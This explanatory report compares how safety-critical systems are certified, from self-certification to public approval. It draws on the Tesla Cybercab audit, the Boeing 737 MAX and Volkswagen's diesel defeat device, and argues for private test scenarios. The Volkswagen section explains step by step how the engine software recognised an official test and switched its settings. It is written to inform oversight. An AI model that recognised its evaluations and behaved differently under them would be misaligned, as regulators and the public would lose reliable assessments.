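# Certification, self-regulation and private test scenarios for safety-critical AI

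## Who checks a safety-critical AI system, and against what tests

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or do serious damage to property or the environment. Aircraft controls, car brakes and pacemakers are old examples, and software that learns its behaviour from data is a newer one, above all in self-driving cars. The company that made such a system, a government regulator or an outside organisation must judge whether it is safe enough to use, and countries and industries divide this job among them in quite different ways.

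Tesla's Cybercab raises the question of who should verify a company's claim that its self-driving car is safe, and how. Tesla put the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The company had itself certified that the car met every federal safety standard that applied to it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an audit of that certification when the cars were already on the road. NHTSA's one-page file on the case, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000. One issue in the audit is how far the certification relied on Tesla's own view that certain standards do not apply to a car like this.

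A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. One concerned the brake standard, which says the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", which the Cybercab lacks. Tesla replied to NHTSA, but passengers cannot read the answers because the public version contains only one sentence, which declares the whole file confidential business information (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

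US standards apply to particular aspects of a vehicle, which NHTSA describes as a relatively small part of it. None yet covers how well software drives. In July 2026 the agency announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first standards that would, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Until those exist, a certificate like Tesla's covers brakes, lamps and mirrors and does not show whether the car will stop for a school bus.

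### Five arrangements

From the least outside involvement to the most, the main arrangements are these:

- Self-regulation: an industry or company sets its own safety rules and checks itself, with no legal approval needed. US guidance of 2017 works this way: NHTSA encourages developers of self-driving systems to publish voluntary safety self-assessments and leaves them to choose how they address each safety topic.
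- Self-certification: the law sets the rule, and the maker itself declares that its product meets it. New cars reach the US market this way, the Cybercab among them.
- Delegated certification: a regulator lets selected employees of the maker carry out part of the certification on its behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration did this with Boeing on the 737 MAX airliner.
- Certification by a private body: an organisation independent of the maker examines the product against set requirements and formally attests that it passes. In the European Union a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated for legally required assessments, examines pacemakers before they go on sale.
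- Approval by a public authority: the state itself decides whether the product may be sold at all. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, traces the agency's power to that gate and finds only haphazard equivalents for AI. For cars this arrangement is type approval, in which a government authority certifies a vehicle type before sale.

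A manufacturer may not issue a self-certificate if, with reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026), a Czech news report on Tesla's Cybercab. In the EU, by contrast, the Cybercab would need type approval before anyone could buy one, according to the same report. The two systems differ mostly in timing, since a European authority examines the car before sale, while NHTSA steps in afterwards if it has grounds for suspicion.

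American manufacturers also have latitude in how they establish compliance. NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the test procedures in its standards govern the agency's own compliance checks. A manufacturer can therefore lawfully certify a car on which the agency could not run those tests.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, instead asked for an exemption from parts of eight federal standards. In July 2026 NHTSA granted one for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years, with a condition that lets the agency widen the permitted operations as Zoox's software matures. Zoox also had to remove or cover every claim that its vehicles fully complied, Centrum.cz reports. Tesla, which declared full compliance, has no cap and did not have to wait. Whatever the audit concludes about the Cybercab, this gives companies an incentive to declare full compliance, because admitting a shortfall brings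 tighter control.

Assessors also differ in how independent they are. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) distinguishes between a company assessing its own products, an assessor under contract to the company, and a reviewer with no contract. People often use "independent audit" for either of the last two, though an assessor who wants the contract renewed may be less independent than a reviewer who never had one.

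### The arguments for each side

Defenders of self-regulation argue that the details needed to judge an AI system, such as its training data and internal safety test results, are either proprietary or known only to the people who built it. According to a 2026 article in Lawfare, government hiring rules and salaries also make it hard to attract outsiders who could interpret those details, even if regulators had full access to them.

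Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, writes that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline", a line that City Journal quotes with approval. The foot-control rule is a fair example. It was written for human drivers, and NHTSA itself proposed in June 2026 to drop the requirement for driverless vehicles.

Cost is the remaining complaint. *The Case for Private AI Governance* (Kevin Frazier, The Regulatory Review, 2025) estimates that lawyers' fees for even a small task, such as updating a privacy policy, can take about ten per cent of a start-up's monthly budget. Large companies absorb such costs easily, and the City Journal article warns that the most vocal and best-funded groups will shape the rules in their own favour.

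In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Gavoor (2026) expects industry self-regulation to become a primary means of governing AI in the United States in the near term, because Congress is slow and divided and the Supreme Court has weakened the agencies that might otherwise act. His stronger models are organisations that write enforceable rulebooks, audit their members and punish them by withdrawing membership, certification or market access, and he does not defend relying on a company's word alone. He sees antitrust law as the main limit, since these organisations consist of competitors agreeing on how to behave.

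The usual precedent for self-regulation is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Google and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis among those who want an equivalent for AI. Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend a looser system of voluntary standards, developed through an open process with many parties, which they present as a "second-best" where ideal governance is out of reach.

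The oldest objection to self-regulation is that the maker gains from a favourable verdict. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a Reuters investigation and alleges that Tesla promoted its Full Self-Driving software with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. Outside assessments can also favour the maker. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's robotaxis had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, as reported in Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026). This figure is more credible than a similar one from Waymo would be, because the insurers do not sell cars.

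Critics also argue that competition rewards haste. Damian Valles, an engineering professor at Texas State University, told FOX 7 Austin's *Federal government examines safety of Tesla Cybercabs* that "we have it backwards" and that an oversight agency should certify such cars before they go into service. City Journal argues for self-regulation but nearly concedes the point about competition, complaining that AI companies' instinct is to compete when they need to collaborate.

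The last objection is that the public cannot check industry's safety claims. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, asked in March 2026 for policies that did not rest on "unverified assurances from industry", according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). Tesla's one-sentence public filing is a clear example of the problem.

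Gavoor observes that companies govern themselves partly to keep legislators away, and he sees this as a reason for them to do it well. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* treats the same motive as a danger, because a voluntary scheme can weaken support for binding law and leave an appearance of accountability with little behind it.

Many people take intermediate positions. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper with several contributors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, call self-regulation an important first step that is unlikely to be enough. They discuss supervisors with the power to impose penalties, and licences for the most capable models. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, accept that regulators lack technical knowledge and that self-regulation escapes democratic control. They therefore propose that governments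 require companies to buy oversight from private regulators.

How much this matters depends on whether requirements that are too strict do more harm than ones that are too weak. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series on autonomous systems, warns that overly strict requirements may stifle innovation and leave society exposed to later shocks, while overly weak ones endanger people now. Nobody can settle which is worse in the abstract. But several of the claims above are factual claims about how makers behave when they do the checking, and aviation and car emissions have long records of that.

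### Why a learned driver is harder to check than a brake

Whoever checks a system needs a standard to check it against. A brake is an easy case. Engineers can specify that it must stop a car of a given weight from a given speed within a given distance. They understand the physics well enough to predict much of its performance at other speeds and loads from a few well-chosen tests. The brake on the last car off the production line also works like the one they tested.

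A self-driving system does not fit this pattern, partly because much of its behaviour is learned. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs match what its developers want on the examples they have, so an inspector may find no line of code for "stop for a school bus". Topcu and colleagues note that such systems can learn unsafe behaviour or become too complex to analyse.

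No full specification exists for how a safety-critical AI system should behave. A good driver sometimes breaks the rules, for example by crossing briefly onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out that an examiner may need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. Speeding because the car has the limit wrong and speeding to escape a collision are different faults, if they are faults at all. Fisher and colleagues also found that most existing standards had little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty. Topcu and colleagues call the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck.

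The range of situations is also vast. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA described driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. The company's 68 per cent figure can still be true, because crash statistics average over ordinary driving and leave out a car that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything. Developers narrow the problem by defining an operational design domain, the road types, speeds and weather in which a system is designed to work. Even within that domain, nobody can list every situation that might arise.

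Finally, a system can change after approval. A software update can alter how a whole fleet drives, so a verdict on one version may not hold for the next. Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance for such systems is never "once and for all", and the expanding permissions in Zoox's exemption are one attempt to act on that. Anderljung and colleagues similarly call for a new risk assessment of a released general-purpose AI model whenever important new information about it emerges.

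Certification is less straightforward than its advocates sometimes suggest, because an outside examiner without a good test is not obviously better than an inside one. In early 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government unit, spoke to experts in fields that included aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently one of the last parts of a safety regime to mature, after the principles, standards and assessment methods it depends on.

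### Scenarios, and why some stay private

Since nobody can write down the full specification, much of the checking consists of testing the system in particular situations. A scenario is a situation that the system must handle, such as another car cutting in. The test environment is the simulator, track or software interface where the test takes place. Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, from a plain sentence to exact numbers. The middle level is a parameterised scenario, which has adjustable values, such as the other car's speed and distance, and can generate many specific tests.

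A developer who knows the tests in advance can build to the test, which means tuning a system to pass them without making it equally good in other situations. In the same way, a learner driver who knew the test route a month ahead could practise those few junctions, pass, and still be dangerous everywhere else. Examiners guard against building to the test by using a private scenario, which is a test scenario, or a specific setting of one, that the developer does not see beforehand.

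The US Office of Management and Budget lists NHTSA's planned rule on self-driving performance with the expectation that its tests will be objective, practicable and repeatable. In an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said he wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. That is reasonable to promise a manufacturer that must legally certify its vehicles, but it is hard to reconcile with hidden tests. Under self-certification, manufacturers check their own vehicles before sale, with no outside examiner to keep the tests secret, so private scenarios could be used only later, when the regulator tests cars already on the road.

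## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification delegated to the manufacturer

The best-documented failure of delegated certification is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 more. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

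The longest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republican members called it "partisan". The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, is drier and narrower but supports the House staff on most technical points.

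### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A type certificate approves a design. Each aircraft built to that design also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. To obtain a type certificate, the manufacturer agrees plans with the FAA for meeting each requirement, then submits analyses and test results. According to the Special Committee to Review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), which the Secretary of Transportation set up after the crashes, the applicant shows that the design complies and the FAA determines whether it does.

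Congress allows the FAA to delegate much of its certification work. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, fully in place since 2009, the agency authorises a company to have a unit of its own employees act for the FAA. During the MAX programme, Boeing's employees in this role were called authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but in this work they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

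The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers because it has too few staff to check everything itself, and because the engineers who know a new aircraft best usually work for the company that designed it. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for the same reasons, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. It intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep anything new or safety-critical. But in 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. On the MAX, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 activities to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

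Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine US auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* and classed aviation as one in which public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. This describes the FAA's powers fairly well, but it is a poor description of how the agency spent its time on the MAX.

Boeing also had the advantage of an old design. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and a company that modifies an approved aircraft can apply for an amended certificate. Examiners then review only the changes and the parts they affect.

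### What the software did

In 2011 Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing decided it had no time to design a new aircraft. Instead it fitted larger engines to the 737, which sits so close to the ground that engineers had to mount them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. In a high-speed turn required for certification, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but the rules require a smooth response. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, and when that did not solve the problem, it turned to software.

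The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), it was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. It used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS lowered the nose without any command from the pilots by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

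The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them on any given flight. A false high reading from that sensor was enough to make MCAS push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Pilots could trim the aircraft back, but MCAS could then start again. The FAA (2021) puts the single sensor and the repeated commands first in its list of safety issues. The sensors were also known to be fragile. They stick out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges hit them, and the House report cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports of failure, repair or adjustment since 2004.

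MCAS became much more powerful late in development. In the first design, it acted only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's programme managers approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

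Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted once per activation and had limited power, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, just after a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor. A third pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry did not mention the cut-out switches, and the next day's crew faced more than 20 MCAS activations without that information.

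### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name and had described it as new. Boeing also says that it told the FAA about the wider operating range and that FAA staff saw the expanded version on test flights. The House report accepts much of this but criticizes how Boeing described the system and what it left out.

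In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. The minutes record a concern that if they stressed that it was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name internally and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid extra training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines, which had 200 MAX aircraft on firm order, promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving to the MAX.

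Other information never reached the agency:

- In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it.
- In December 2015 an authorised representative asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, another raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation, which Boeing colleagues discounted.
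- In August 2017 Boeing learned that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, though it was part of the approved design. An authorised representative consented to leaving the fix until 2020.

The House staff concede that not every failure to report these concerns broke FAA rules, because reporting them was often not required. They also could not tell whether Boeing's conduct was deliberate deception or poor judgement. Volkswagen's deception was deliberate, since its engineers wrote software to recognise an emissions test.

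On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to remove the system from the flight crew manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did. As a result, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was in no position to judge MCAS.

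### Why the assessment missed the danger

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction, taking one second to recognise it and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in that time, which a pilot should easily overcome. Boeing judged that a false activation was not hazardous enough to require a second sensor.

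At the same rate, the full 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds, so a pilot as slow as the one in the 2012 simulator test would have faced the full movement. The joint review found no study to support the four-second figure. It comes from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the three-second part dates from an era when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

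The rules for modified aircraft also did not require anyone to reassess the angle-of-attack sensors, because they were the same as on the previous 737 and nothing new affected them. But MCAS had made a false reading far more dangerous. The joint review recommends that examiners also look at unchanged parts that affect the changed ones, which would have included the sensors.

The FAA originally kept responsibility for the two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it passed one to Boeing's unit in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, after rejecting a draft that needed corrections. It certified the aircraft two months later. Boeing had not updated the certification plans to show the low-speed version of MCAS. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the MAX. FAA and Boeing staff wrote 88 issue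 papers, which record points that need special attention, but none was about MCAS. According to the joint review, such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface pilots use to raise the nose.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its own certification of MCAS. The draft review identified gaps in the information but no "noncompliances". In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. This is worse than finding a broken rule, because it means this aircraft could be approved under the process as written.

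### The 2020 law and Boeing's approvals

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020 with support from both parties, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021). Several provisions respond directly to the MAX case. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, including the ways it can fail. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve each employee who joins a delegated unit, and a manager who interferes with the unit's work can face a civil penalty.

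The law kept delegation, and two months after it passed, the inspector general still judged that Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. The inspector general's website lists two as open, including one to update the rule on modified aircraft. Direct FAA involvement did not guarantee independence either. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times during the MAX's recertification.

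The approvals the FAA took back from Boeing were mostly airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. It began issuing these itself for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 after production defects. From 29 September 2025 it shared the work with Boeing, each issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA also renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years from June 2025. Issuing airworthiness certificates itself lets the FAA check manufacturing. That might have caught the dead sensor alert, because aircraft with that fault did not match their approved design, but MCAS was part of the design.

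### Whether the case counts against delegation

The FAA issued the MAX's type certificate and could have kept any item for its own review, so Boeing did not, strictly speaking, certify itself. Critics often cite the MAX as proof that self-certification fails, and they do have evidence that employees struggle to act for a regulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised representatives, 39 per cent of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a later FAA survey, 43 per cent of responding safety staff thought the agency delegated too much.

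Defenders of delegation point out that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in the two decades before the Lion Air crash, and that the FAA delegated throughout that period. The joint review concludes that, with adequate FAA engagement, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety".

The record is good evidence that flying can be very safe when certification work is delegated. It is weaker evidence that delegating 79 of 91 activities is harmless, because the delegated share rose over time and better engines, training and air traffic control also reduced accidents. The 787, also certified under the current programme, was grounded in 2013 after battery fires.

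The authorised representatives were the people best placed to disclose problems, so blaming the failure on disclosure rather than delegation is only partly convincing. Still, if the FAA had made every finding itself, it would have depended on Boeing for the same test data, and it lacked the engineers to do the work. The agency also made mistakes unrelated to delegation. Its emergency directive after the Lion Air crash did not mention MCAS, and it let the MAX fly until 13 March 2019, after China, the EU and Canada had grounded it.

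The 737 MAX case shows in unusual detail how delegated certification can fail, but not how often it does. Nor does it show whether government engineers would have caught the fault, because nobody certified the same aircraft both ways. The case supports requiring delegates to report safety concerns to the regulator. It is also a caution for those who would license AI models the way aircraft are certified, since a licensing authority also depends on what the developer tells it.

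### Aviation's rules for machine learning

MCAS was ordinary software that followed fixed rules an engineer could read, yet the assessment missed what those rules would do with a faulty sensor. Machine-learned functions are as hard to inspect in an aircraft as in a car, and they fit badly with aviation's software standards, which call for developers to trace code back to written requirements.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned systems, whose training ends before approval, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and building up experience. The roadmap sets no requirements, so an American manufacturer must agree on a method with the agency for each project.

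The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards a general standard. Its 2024 concept paper covers models that assist a human or share tasks with one, provided that training stops before approval. Developers have to define the model's operating conditions and show that the training data represent them. From November 2025 to early 2026, EASA consulted on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Neither authority's document provides a way to approve a system that keeps learning in flight.

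## Volkswagen's diesel cars: a product built to recognise its test

Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold hundreds of thousands of diesel cars in the United States whose emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, met the legal limit in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road. The cars contained a defeat device, which US law defines as a part of the design that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. The law allows exceptions, for example where the engine needs protection from damage.

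In the United States, carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards, but for emissions they need government approval before sale. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) each issue a certificate. The manufacturer runs the official tests and submits the results with its application, along with a description of every device that changes how the emission controls work. Volkswagen's cars had both certificates. In its plea agreement with the Justice Department, the company accepted that regulators had issued them based on what its employees wrote in the applications.

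The agreement also explains the motive. In about 2006, Volkswagen supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter US limits due in 2007 and attract enough buyers. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. According to New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the rules required 120,000.

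### A test that anyone could look up

In an official emissions test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a speed profile, which gives the speed for each moment of the test. The main US profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres of simulated city driving with frequent stops. The procedure also fixes the laboratory temperature and the car's condition.

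Publishing all of this lets any independent laboratory repeat the test and compare results, but a fixed test is also easy to recognise. Europe also used a single profile, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) blames the scandal on this reliance on one precisely defined test, which made cheating a trivial programming task.

General Motors exploited a known test before Volkswagen did. From 1991 to 1995, it sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Regulators missed it because they tested cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

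### How the software recognised the test

The most detailed account of Volkswagen's software comes from Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, who took apart the code of the engine control unit, the computer that manages the engine. Bosch supplied the unit and wrote its software, and carmakers adjusted the settings. The test detector appeared in Bosch's documentation as the "acoustic condition", and it worked in stages:

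1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide that almost any start qualified.
2. Once the car passed a set speed, the software started a clock and compared the distance travelled with an upper and a lower limit for that moment. Each pair of limits formed a corridor around the distance a car would cover in an official test. Later versions had seven corridors.
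3. If the car strayed outside a corridor, the software ruled out that test. When it had ruled out all seven, it switched the engine to its road settings.

The software therefore treated every drive as a test until the car's movements showed otherwise. Contag and colleagues point out that such a detector can be crude as long as it never mistakes a test for ordinary driving, which would expose the company. The opposite error only makes the car run cleaner for a few minutes.

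According to the Bosch documents, the detector affected one or two engine subsystems in 2005 and up to ten in 2009, including fuel injection and exhaust recirculation.

Most people remember the steering wheel as the signal, because it hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The EPA's 2015 notice to Volkswagen, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the wheel's position alongside vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure. Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of the software and found a likely test detector in 406, but a steering check in only four. Those four were all for the Passat and dated from December 2014, when CARB was already investigating. Some of the researchers' material came from car-tuning websites, and they could not guarantee that all of it was authentic, though key parts matched the code. On this evidence,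 time and distance were enough to identify a test in most of the cars.

### The on-road study

The gap came to light when West Virginia University measured emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit group that advises governments, commissioned the study. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

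Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. All three had US and Californian approval, and none showed a fault code. The researchers fitted each with a portable emissions measurement system, an exhaust analyser small enough to travel with the car, and drove five routes in California. One route followed the motorway between Ontario and downtown Los Angeles, another climbed from Ontario to Mount Baldy, and the other three ran through the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

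| Car | How it removes NOx | NOx on the five routes | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catalyst that traps NOx | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | Urea injected into the exhaust | 5 to 20 times the limit | Under half the limit |
| C | Urea injected into the exhaust | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | Not tested |

The laboratory results came from CARB's own test centre, where Cars A and B, both Volkswagens, passed by a comfortable margin. Ordinary explanations do not account well for the gap between the laboratory and road results. An engine pollutes most when it is cold, but the laboratory test included a cold start and the road tests began with warm engines, which should if anything have made the road figures lower. Car B also met the limit on flat stretches of the long road trip at a steady motorway speed, though its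 average for the trip was six times the limit.

Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars they tested and did not allege cheating. Three cars were too few to show how common the problem was, but comparing the same car's emissions on the road and in the laboratory did not require a large sample.

### The notices of 2015

The EPA and CARB confronted Volkswagen with the findings in May 2014 (Daly and Krisher, 2015, *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*). The company recalled cars later that year, but the recall brought little improvement. It admitted what it had done on 3 September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

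The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, it covered about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines and alleged emissions of up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen put the number of cars with the software at 11 million worldwide. A second notice, on 2 November, covered 3.0-litre cars that emitted up to nine times the standard. The EPA's *Volkswagen Violations* records that the company then admitted to a device in every 3.0-litre diesel it had sold in the US since 2009. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* gives a total of about 590,000 US cars.

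A public authority had certified Volkswagen's diesel cars, and many critics of self-certification want the same for self-driving cars. Tests in the authority's own laboratory would have given the same wrong result, because the cars could recognise the test. Volkswagen held out for 16 months after seeing the evidence, and confessed when it could not get government approval to sell its new models.

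Senator Bill Nelson complained that the EPA had been "asleep at the switch" for seven years. Christopher Grundler, who ran its vehicle emissions office, replied that the agency had the equipment but had used it on heavy trucks, because diesel passenger cars produced far less than one per cent of vehicle emissions of NOx and other pollutants. He also disputed that the EPA on its own would never have caught Volkswagen. His reasoning about priorities is sensible, but it shows how a company in a small part of the market can go unchecked for years.

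### Testing under undisclosed conditions

A week after the first notice, the EPA wrote to all manufacturers that it might test any vehicle using "driving cycles and conditions that may reasonably be expected" in normal use, to look for defeat devices (EPA, 2015). These tests would be in addition to the standard ones, and manufacturers should expect approval to take longer. The agency did not specify a speed profile, temperature or route, so engineers had nothing exact to program against. Press reports described the change as on-road testing, but the letter does not mention roads.

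The EPA needed no new law to run undisclosed tests, because an existing regulation already allowed them. The published standard cycles still determine whether a car meets the emissions limit, so manufacturers keep a fixed target. The EPA uses the undisclosed cycles to investigate whether the car's emission controls work differently in other conditions.

CARB had taken a similar approach. In a letter to Volkswagen, CARB (2015) reported that "non-traditional defeat device screening cycles" had exposed an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with 3.0-litre engines. According to ScienceBlog, the software in these larger cars changed its settings exactly one second after the first phases of the standard test ended. A slightly longer test could therefore reveal the change.

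The new tests then helped to find problems at another company. In its *Notice of Violation* (2017), the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight devices that altered emission controls in about 103,828 Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram pickups. One device shut off exhaust recirculation on a timer. Others made the controls less effective at temperatures outside the range of the official test. The EPA said that one or more might be defeat devices, but it had not yet concluded that they were because the company could still try to show that an exception applied.

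### Europe's on-road test

Other manufacturers' diesel cars in Europe also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. This attracted less outrage than Volkswagen's fraud, partly because the manufacturers did not hide their devices and claimed that the devices fell under legal exemptions.

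The European Union's remedy was to move part of the approval test onto public roads, with portable equipment like that used in West Virginia's study. New models have had to meet the limits of this real driving emissions test since September 2017. The route is not fixed, but the trip must last between 90 and 120 minutes and cover roughly equal distances in town, in the country and on motorways. It can take place at altitudes up to 1,300 metres and at temperatures from about −7°C to the mid-thirties. Traffic and weather also vary from one test to the next.

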